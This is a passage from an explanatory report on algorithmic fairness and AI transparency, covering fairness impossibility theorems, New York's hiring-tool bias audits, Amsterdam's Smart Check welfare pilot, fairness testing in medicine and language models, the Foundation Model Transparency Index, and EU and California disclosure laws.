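The bank's numbers show why. Suppose its scores are probabilities from 0 to 1. If they are calibrated, the scores in each group must add up to the number of people who would default, which is 500 in group A and 200 in group B. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of those who would default. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so

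500x + 500y = 500

800x + 200y = 200

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The bank could even give everyone the same score, although that would not help it choose borrowers. The theorem also applies to human judges who estimate risks.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) note in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers on educational and employment tests had already found such conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. The paper also includes demographic parity in the conflict. When base rates differ, a score that satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds at every cut-off carries no information about the outcome, and no calibrated score can satisfy demographic parity at every cut-off.

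Their main theorem goes further, stating that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass any finite checklist of fairness criteria and still violate another criterion. A "criterion" here can be almost any numerical comparison between the groups, including many that nobody would consider a matter of fairness, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

### How much the theorems rule out

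The theorems concern exact equality, but a bank might accept a gap of a few percentage points. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that even approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but their result leaves open how much room a practical tolerance allows. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) looked for combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that differed between the two groups by no more than a set tolerance. Across a grid of possible base rates, the number of such combinations rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points.

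They then examined 32 combinations of a prediction task and a protected characteristic, from five real datasets. In 29 of them, they could select some number of people fairly on all three measures. A five-point tolerance generally worked when base rates differed by up to ten points, and sometimes by up to 20. But the method relied on people's known outcomes, which a real system does not have. The experiment therefore shows that fair selections exist, but not how to train a model to find them.

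A gap can also be small in percentage points but large in relative terms. Suppose the bank flagged only a third as many people in each group, with the same precision. The false positive rates would fall to 6.7% and 1.7%, a gap of five points. But reliable borrowers in group A would still be four times as likely to be turned down, and the bank would miss 80% of defaulters. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) measures disparity as a ratio, which would not improve in this case.

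Other researchers relax different assumptions. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) showed that a system can sometimes have calibrated scores and still make decisions with equal error rates, provided the designer imposes the two conditions separately. Precision must then differ between groups whose base rates differ. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) allows the decision rule to change base rates, since people may behave differently when they know how a system will judge them. In its model, equal error rates and equal precision can hold together. The result is promising where people can respond to incentives, but it does not help a bank choose among this year's applicants.

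Even if the definitions conflict, they may not matter equally in a given case. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives the maximum sentence to everyone with a high risk score and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. If those sentences are a year apart, then at the COMPAS rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than their white counterparts. This is a strong reason to look at false positive rates when a flag leads to punishment. Missed cases usually do more harm than false positives when a flag brings tutoring or medical care.

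Comparing the harms of the two kinds of error can narrow the choice, but people also disagree about how large those harms are. Estimates cited by Chouldechova put the harm of missing a reoffender at 2.6 to more than 15 times the harm of a wrong flag. The errors also harm different people, since a wrong flag harms the defendant and a missed reoffender may harm a future victim.

A deeper objection is that the arrest records behind the COMPAS base rates miss many offenders. Police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to the FBI. Suppose half the people in both groups reoffend, but police catch all of the reoffenders in group A and only 40% of those in group B. The records would then show base rates of 50% and 20%. The identity would still hold for figures calculated from these records, but the figures would be misleading about who reoffends.

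Accurate base rates can also result from injustice. If employers discriminate against group A, its members may really default more often because they earn less. Better records would not change the bank's predictions or remove the mathematical conflict. The bank or lawmakers would have to decide how far lending should make up for unfairness elsewhere. Equalised odds and equal precision don't address that question, because both use the actual outcome as the standard for judging predictions. Demographic parity does not depend on the outcome, so it can appeal to people who distrust the base rates.

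### Reducing bias in the data, the training or the cut-offs

A developer can intervene before, during or after training. Before training, the developer can resample the data so that the groups have equal base rates. The bank could keep all 500 people in group A who repaid and only 125 of the 500 who defaulted, which would lower the group's base rate to 20%. This is easy to do with any model, but it discards data and makes group A appear to default less often than it does, so the scores would tend to understate the group's risk.

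Resampling can also give a false impression of success. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study of hiring data by Sariola and colleagues (2026), in which resampling appeared to achieve parity on the usual measures. But data from audit studies, which typically compare how employers respond to matched applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

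During training, a developer can penalise the model for using information about people's group. In adversarial training, a second model learns to predict each person's group from the first model's internal representation of the data, while the first model learns to make that prediction difficult. The developer chooses how much weight this has compared with accuracy.

Narrowing the gaps between groups in both selection rates and error rates reduces predictive power, and Matsui Smola and Smola calculate the minimum loss. Predictive power here is the rate at which a system flags people with the outcome minus the rate at which it flags people without it. This difference multiplied by the gap in base rates cannot exceed the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The bank's base rates differ by 30 points, so if it flags defaulters 40 points more often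 than reliable borrowers, the gap in selection rates and the larger of the other two gaps must add up to at least 12 points. In tests on COMPAS and two income datasets, adversarial training and two similar methods mostly lost considerably more predictive power than this minimum.

After training, the bank can change the cut-offs without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues choose a separate cut-off for each group, and sometimes use a lottery between two cut-offs to make the error rates match exactly. Equal opportunity does not require a lottery. The bank could raise group A's cut-off until it turned down only 5% of the group's reliable borrowers, as it does in group B. It would then also lend to more people in group A who default.

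Equalised odds can have much less attractive consequences. Suppose the bank has only the flags, without the underlying scores, and leaves group A's decisions alone. It can match the error rates by approving about 11% of group B's flagged applicants at random and refusing about 16% of its unflagged applicants. It would then turn down 160 reliable borrowers in group B instead of 40, without making any more loans to group A. Matsui Smola and Smola found a milder version of this pattern when they adjusted cut-offs on their three datasets. Equalising error rates reduced predictive power only for the group that was easier to predict.

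Separate cut-offs also require the bank to know each applicant's group and to treat two people with the same score differently, which discrimination law may forbid. Collecting better information about group A avoids that problem. If the bank could predict defaults in group A more accurately, it could refuse fewer of that group's reliable borrowers without making worse decisions about anyone in group B.

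## Fairness tested in hiring, welfare, medicine and language models

A definition of fairness affects people only when someone tests a real system against it and acts on the result. New York City has required fairness tests of hiring software since 2023, and Amsterdam tested its own welfare software before and during a live trial. Neither effort produced a system that anyone could show to be fair, though for different reasons.

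### Hiring: New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

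The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most often selected group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 white applicants and 24 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 24% divided by 40%, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, the rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method works against a group. The tool would have to select 32 Black applicants to reach 0.8.

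Local Law 144 has no such pass mark. An employer that published a ratio of 0.6 would have met its duties under the law and could keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The ratio is a form of demographic parity, so it does not show whether the tool picked the right people.

Auditors must calculate ratios for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic categories and for every combination of the two, and some of these groups are tiny. The city's worked example has 2,571 applicants, including 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selects seven of these women, for a ratio of 0.789, the only one in the example below 0.8. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Because such small numbers are unreliable, an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary still gives the group's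 size and selection rate. The 17 women fall below that threshold, so an auditor could omit the one ratio that might have worried a reader.

Many tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. An auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, so the groups appear equal. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. The audit would miss this difference because it tests a cut-off that the employer does not use.

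### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers, ending up with audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

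These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. A tool falls under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each company decides for itself whether the rules apply, and outsiders cannot check that decision. The researchers call this "null compliance", because a missing report proves neither compliance nor a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

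Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. That may be rational, because a company that ignores the law risks at most about $547,500 a year in fines for one tool, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

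*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are closer than they seem, because each audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to count it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

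The true ratios could be lower or higher, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and her co-authors worked out how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, the selection rate of any one group must lie between

selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to that group and that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, for a ratio of 0.9, and there are 50 more applicants of unknown sex. Women's selection rate could then be anything from 30% to 63%, and their ratio, with men's rate held fixed, anything from 0.6 to 1.27. In the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. The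 researchers accept that the assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share would be 28%.

Some audits had more basic faults. Auditors may use artificial test data when a tool has too little history, and some gave invented applicants random scores, which cannot show how the tool treats people. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires. Employers may also pool their data with that of other companies that use the same tool, so readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted it.

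In a December 2025 report, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department. This is a serious fault because enforcement relies on complaints. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints.

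New York's law used a weak measure of fairness and set no threshold, but poor enforcement was the biggest problem. A better measure would have changed little while employers could decide that the law did not cover them and the city rarely checked. A legal minimum of 0.8 might even have given more employers a reason to stay outside the law's scope.

The four-fifths rule is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines behind it rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its interpretive parts of those guidelines, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026, the National Law Review reported. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the employer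 report that supplies the race and sex categories for New York's audits. The city's formula does not use the 0.8 threshold, so the audits could continue without the rule. But much of the pressure on employers to correct a low ratio came from the risk of federal action, which has shrunk. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Welfare: Amsterdam's Smart Check

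Amsterdam voluntarily did most of what New York's employers avoided. In 2019 its welfare office began designing Smart Check, a system to flag benefit applications that should be investigated. The Netherlands was then learning that a national algorithm had helped officials wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud, a scandal that led the government to resign in 2021. Amsterdam's investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a higher share of cases.

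The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that the designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as inputs such as postcodes that can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. These records were weak training data because they contained caseworkers' judgements, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had found fault with one group too readily, the model would learn to do the same.

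For its fairness test, Amsterdam chose the false positive share, the share of all applicants in a group whom the system wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The false positive rate, by contrast, is calculated only among applicants who did not deserve investigation. Journalists obtained the model and its results from the city, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the original version.

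| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not deserve investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Among applicants whose applications were in order, the system flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.7 times as often as Dutch applicants. On the city's chosen measure, the false positive share, the ratio was only 1.3. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. The false positive share made the gap look smaller because it divides by everyone in each group, including people the system was right to flag. In the last row the disparity is reversed, since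 a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. ProPublica and Northpointe had argued over a similar conflict between measures in COMPAS.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite bias, against Dutch applicants and women.

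To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western background and a faulty application. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal.

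After the correction, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as expected when definitions of fairness conflict mathematically. The city had adjusted only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be flagged without cause, and that gap widened too.

Between June and August 2023 Smart Check screened every new application in a live pilot, and the direction of the bias changed. Now the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one would uncover a real problem barely improved on the caseworkers' record. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project. (The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last edited in September 2025, dates the pilot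 from April to July. It marks the system as out of use but still credits it with treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.)

Part of the problem was that the system flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, a cut-off that Lighthouse Reports concluded was probably too low for the pilot. More than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the real population. If 50 of 100 people deserve investigation, the original model's error rates for Dutch applicants produce about 22 correct flags and 13 wrong ones. If only seven do, the same rates produce about three correct flags and 24 wrong ones. The false positive rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the system is nearly useless to investigators and burdens many people who don't deserve investigation.

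A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but the cut-off does not explain why those flags fell on different groups. Lighthouse Reports gives no firm cause, but one plausible reason is that the weights suited the old investigations and overcorrected when a different mix of people applied. Whatever the cause, equal results on past data were poor evidence that the system would treat groups equally in use.

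Amsterdam's enforcement worked because the city had agreed to judge the system by its results and stopped it when they were bad. The threshold was wrong but easy to change. The measurement failed because the city trained the model on disputed labels and tested its correction on data unlike the pilot's.

In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, asked the city to drop the experiment. It argued that using an algorithm to score every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Comparisons between groups could not have settled this objection, because a burden shared equally by all groups could still be out of proportion to the amount of fraud.

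### Medicine: what researchers have and have not tested

Medical researchers have published far more fairness tests than New York's employers, but almost all of those tests used the records of past patients. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) screened 11,133 papers from searches up to September 2024 and kept 467. All 467 used retrospective data, and 308 used only public datasets.

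Much of the research on fairness in medical AI covers specialties with large public datasets, such as cancer care, radiology, cardiology and critical care. Anaesthesiology, rheumatology, family medicine, haematology and several others had fewer than five papers each, even though AI is also used in those fields. An earlier review had found around 200 studies of AI in oral health by 2020, yet Liu and colleagues found only one on its fairness.

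The papers cover patient groups just as unevenly. Race or ethnicity appears in 56% of them, sex or gender in 52% and age in 30%. Socioeconomic status is the next most common, though well behind age, and religion and sexual orientation appear in one paper each. Few papers examine combinations, such as older Black women, although New York requires combinations in its otherwise limited audits.

Bias can also enter through a measurement that looks neutral. The MELD score, which helps decide who gets a liver transplant, uses creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Women typically have less creatinine than men, but the score applies the same reference standard to both, so it tends to underestimate kidney problems in women and lowers their chance of a transplant. Checking that the formula treats every number alike would not reveal this. Liu and colleagues suggest using cystatin C, a marker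 that varies less by sex, as an alternative.

Most of the papers (435, or 93%) defined fairness by comparing groups. Most of these compared the model's performance across groups, such as its accuracy or the share of sick patients it identified, and 134 compared how often it gave each group a positive result. Only 20 papers dealt with individual fairness, and seven of those used counterfactual tests. Another 18 studied fair allocation, mostly of computing work and data between hospitals rather than physical resources such as vaccines.

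Only 14 papers checked calibration, which is surprising because doctors often use risk scores directly and need a given score to mean the same thing for every patient. A closely related check revealed the racial bias in the US care management software.

Of the 467 papers, 267 tried to reduce bias, and the other 200 only looked for it. Most of the attempts changed how the model was trained. Thirty-one adjusted the model's output after training, typically with different cut-offs for different groups. Clinicians took part in 33 of the studies, mainly to judge outputs or to test how doctors work with the model.

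The main weakness of fairness testing in medicine is therefore the measure used. A model can be equally accurate for men and women on old records and still lead to unequal care, for instance if doctors trust its advice less for one group or some patients have more trouble getting the treatment it recommends. Thresholds and enforcement have hardly played a role, because a study of past records does not determine whether a hospital may use the model.

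### Language models: testing open-ended text

To calculate a false positive rate, an auditor needs to know what the system decided, whether it was right and which group the person belongs to. Often an auditor can't learn any of this from a chatbot's reply. If someone asks for a reference letter, the result may be lukewarm but contain no errors. The chatbot may have no information about the user's ethnicity, and the person treated unfairly may be the one the letter describes, not the user. The same request can also produce a different letter each time.

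How hard it is to test a language model for fairness depends on how people use it. If a company asks the model to score CVs and interviews those who score above 70, the model is sorting people, so the impact ratio works as it does for any other tool. For open-ended text, testers have to set up a situation that produces something they can count.

Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions to test language models for stereotyping. For example, a model might read that a man and a woman sat the same maths exam, and then be asked which of them failed. The only correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Testers count how often the model picks one of them anyway, and how often its choice follows the stereotype.

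| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "The passage does not say" | 90 | 50 |
| Names the woman | 8 | 2 |
| Names the man | 2 | 48 |

Model A is right far more often than Model B, but 80% of its errors follow the stereotype. Model B is strongly biased against men, but a test that counted only stereotyped answers would pass it. A tester therefore needs both the number of errors and their direction. The benchmark should also include passages that state who failed, because otherwise a model that always declined to answer would get full marks.

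A high score on these questions is limited evidence of how a model will behave in other uses. Picking one of three answers has little in common with writing a reference letter, so the test may lack content validity. If the questions are public, they may also end up in a model's training data, which could raise its score without improving its behavior elsewhere.

Paired-name tests come closer to real use. The tester sends the same request twice, changing only the name, for example from Emily to Lakisha, and compares the replies. The method resembles hiring audit studies. It is only a rough test of counterfactual fairness because only the name changes. A name can suggest age, class or religion as well as ethnicity, so testers need many names for each group.

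When a language model writes a letter or gives advice, someone still has to decide what makes one reply worse than another. Testers can count particular words, ask people to rate the replies or have another model grade them, but each method has its own reliability and validity problems. Liu and colleagues call for new ways to measure bias in unstructured output. In the medical papers they reviewed, work on generative models focused on how the wording of a prompt changes the way demographic groups appear in the output. None of those papers tried to correct the output afterwards.

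Random variation can also look like bias, because a model may judge the same CV differently on two runs. Suppose a model reads 1,000 CVs twice, once under the name Emily and once under the name Lakisha, and recommends an interview or a rejection each time. In 60 cases it recommends an interview only for Emily, and in 30 only for Lakisha. To measure the noise, the tester should also run the same CVs twice as Emily. If those two runs disagree in 80 cases, split evenly, then most of the 90 disagreements between the names could be noise. The sign of bias is the 60 to 30 split, which noise alone would rarely produce.

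The choice of threshold matters here too. If the model also recommended 440 of the CVs under both names, Emily would get 500 interviews and Lakisha 470, giving an impact ratio of 0.94, well above four-fifths. But the four-fifths rule was meant for groups of different applicants, whose qualifications may differ. These CVs were identical, so the candidates' records cannot explain the difference of 30 interviews.

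## Transparency: what is disclosed, to whom, and how it is scored

Outsiders who want to judge an AI system usually depend on what its provider or deployer chooses or is required to disclose. Journalists could examine Amsterdam's Smart Check because the city gave them the model and its results, but outsiders could not judge the hiring tools of New York employers that had posted no audit.

### Different audiences need different information

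People often use "transparency" to cover explainability as well as disclosure. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asks people to imagine choosing a model for a new chatbot and rank the kinds of transparency they would value. The options include explanations of individual answers, information about training data, and comparisons with other models.

What an organisation should disclose depends on who will use the information and what they can do with it.

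| Audience | What they need to find out | Typical disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Whether a system was involved, and how to challenge the result | A notice or label |
| Deployers | What the system is for, and where it performs badly | Instructions for use, a model card |
| Regulators | Whether the provider or deployer broke a rule | Technical files and logs, often confidential |
| Researchers | Whether they can reproduce the provider's results | Data, code, access to the model |
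| The public | Which systems an organisation uses or sells, and with what risks | A register entry, a system card |

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues write in *Accountability Capture* (2025) that useful information must be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who receive it. The complete technical file for the bank's loan score might meet all four criteria for a regulator, but an applicant would get more from one page that explained the score and told her whom to call.

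### What the documents contain

Two proposals shaped much of today's AI documentation. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a set of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and suitable uses. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short summary of a trained model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its performance, preferably for each group separately. A good model card for the US care management software would have stated that the software predicts medical costs. A hospital could then have asked whether cost was a sensible stand-in for medical need.

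A system card covers the whole product, including the filters, tools and standing instructions that a company adds to the model. This wider scope matters because the same model may refuse a dangerous request in a chatbot with a filter and answer it in a product without one. AI companies often publish a system card with a major release and include the results of their safety tests.

Some governments also keep public registers of the algorithms they use. An entry typically gives the system's purpose, its data and the department responsible. That department usually writes the entry itself, so the entry may be flattering or out of date, like the Dutch register's entry for Smart Check.

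All these documents are records about a system, and they mostly describe how it should work. Chappidi and colleagues contrast them with records from a system, such as event logs, which show what it did. The bank's log might contain the time of each application, the inputs, the score and whether a loan officer overruled it. Without such records, no one could find out that loan officers made exceptions mostly for men. Software can record most of this automatically, but the officer has to enter the reason for an exception. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Outsiders will rarely see the logs, which often contain personal data.

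Information can also be public but hard to find. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) looked for evidence on how ethically developers had sourced 26 models that write code. They covered 20 aspects, including consent, licensing, energy use and wages. A language model read each document, answered five yes-or-no questions per aspect and quoted a passage to support every yes. On the model cards alone, the average score was 1.77 out of 5. When the team followed the cards' references to technical papers and other documents, the average rose to 2.82.

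None of the 26 model cards reported carbon emissions in the standard field, although some technical papers gave the figures. An automated inventory tool found the paper for OLMo 2 7B but listed the model's energy use as missing, even though the paper reports 131 megawatt-hours for pretraining.

Reading only the cards also reversed the trend in scores from one release to the next. The cards showed 14 large declines and seven large improvements, while the full set of documents showed seven large declines and 16 large improvements. Following references is also risky, because a linked paper may describe a different version of the model. Some information seems to be missing altogether, since the average scores for fair wages, working conditions and legal employment were 1.62 or lower even with every document included.

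### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known score for AI companies' transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other US universities have published since 2023. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that companies can build into many products, such as chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition, which scores each company on its flagship model.

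The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern upstream resources, such as training data, computing power and the people who label data. Thirty concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The other 36 concern downstream use, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how people can report problems.

For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to report on their practices, and seven agreed. The team compiled reports on six more from public information, with help from an AI agent whose findings the researchers reviewed by hand. They then scored each report against the indicators and discussed the results with the companies. In the first edition, companies could formally rebut their scores. Companies can also respond by disclosing more, which is part of the index's purpose. In 2024, they responded by publishing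 new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

Each indicator has a name, a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. To earn the point for "train-test overlap", a developer must measure how much of the material in its capability tests also appears in the model's training data, and publish the result. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, or 90%. If 300 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right, it answered 600 of the other 700 correctly, or 86%. Its accuracy on new questions will probably be closer to 86% than to 90%. No company earned this point in 2025.

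Measuring overlap is difficult because a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can also reproduce a passage word for word without having trained on it, by joining fragments from elsewhere. The indicator gives a point for disclosing the overlap, so a developer that reported an overlap of 30% would get the same point as one that reported no overlap.

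| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Indicators | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Researchers' search |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Original 100 | Company reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Revised 100 | Seven company reports, six by researchers |

In 2025 the scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may be better placed to ask for documentation. IBM was the only company that described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about their energy use, carbon emissions or water use, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

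Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, does not make a company transparent in this sense. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their models but averaged only 30 points.

The averages are hard to compare across years. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same indicators, but companies wrote their own reports only in 2024. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators, making several stricter, and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the apparent drop from 58.

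However, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

The total score is a weak measure of useful transparency. A company gets one point for publishing its organisation chart and one for disclosing its train-test overlap, although most buyers would learn far more from the second. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies that put more effort into the process also score higher. The answers to individual indicators are more informative than the total, especially for a buyer or legislator who wants to know what companies will not disclose voluntarily.

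### What the law requires

Europe and California have made some of these disclosures compulsory.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers of certain systems, including chatbots and image generators | That people are dealing with AI, or that AI produced or altered the content |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model duties | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and a public summary of training content |
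| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | A high-level public summary of training data |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most computationally intensive models | Reports on new models and serious safety incidents; the largest developers must also publish a safety framework |

Article 50 mainly requires disclosure to the people who encounter a system. A provider must design a chatbot so that users know it is a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. A deployer must disclose deepfakes and tell people when it uses a system to recognise their emotions. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

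The duties for general-purpose models serve three other audiences. Authorities can request the technical documentation, companies that build products with the model get information about its abilities and limits, and the public gets a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission provides a template for the public summary, which must cover the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. A voluntary code of practice details the technical documentation, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, turns those requirements into a checklist for comparing models. This helps public bodies that would otherwise have to investigate each model's risks themselves.

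California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, lists twelve topics that AI developers must cover when they disclose their training data. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size and the dates of collection (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers must also disclose whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material, and whether they bought or licensed the data. They do not have to list individual works.

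California's SB 53, passed in 2025, addresses catastrophic risk and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Larger developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are confidential, and the office's first public summary is due in 2027.

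### What companies have published

There is more evidence on AB 2013 than on the other rules. Shen and colleagues compared the summaries that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted. OpenAI's is short and names only broad sources, such as public data, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every topic. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the three summaries was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

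xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, published a similarly broad summary and also sued California. It argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law for xAI. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would win, as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but did not find it likely. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in effect.

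There is less evidence on the European rules. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on the 2025 index than those that did not, mostly because they disclosed more about downstream matters such as usage policies. The difference could also reflect the kind of company that signs. The 2025 scores also reflect how companies behaved before August 2026, when the Commission became able to fine providers of general-purpose models and most of Article 50 began to apply.

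### Three gaps between disclosure and accountability

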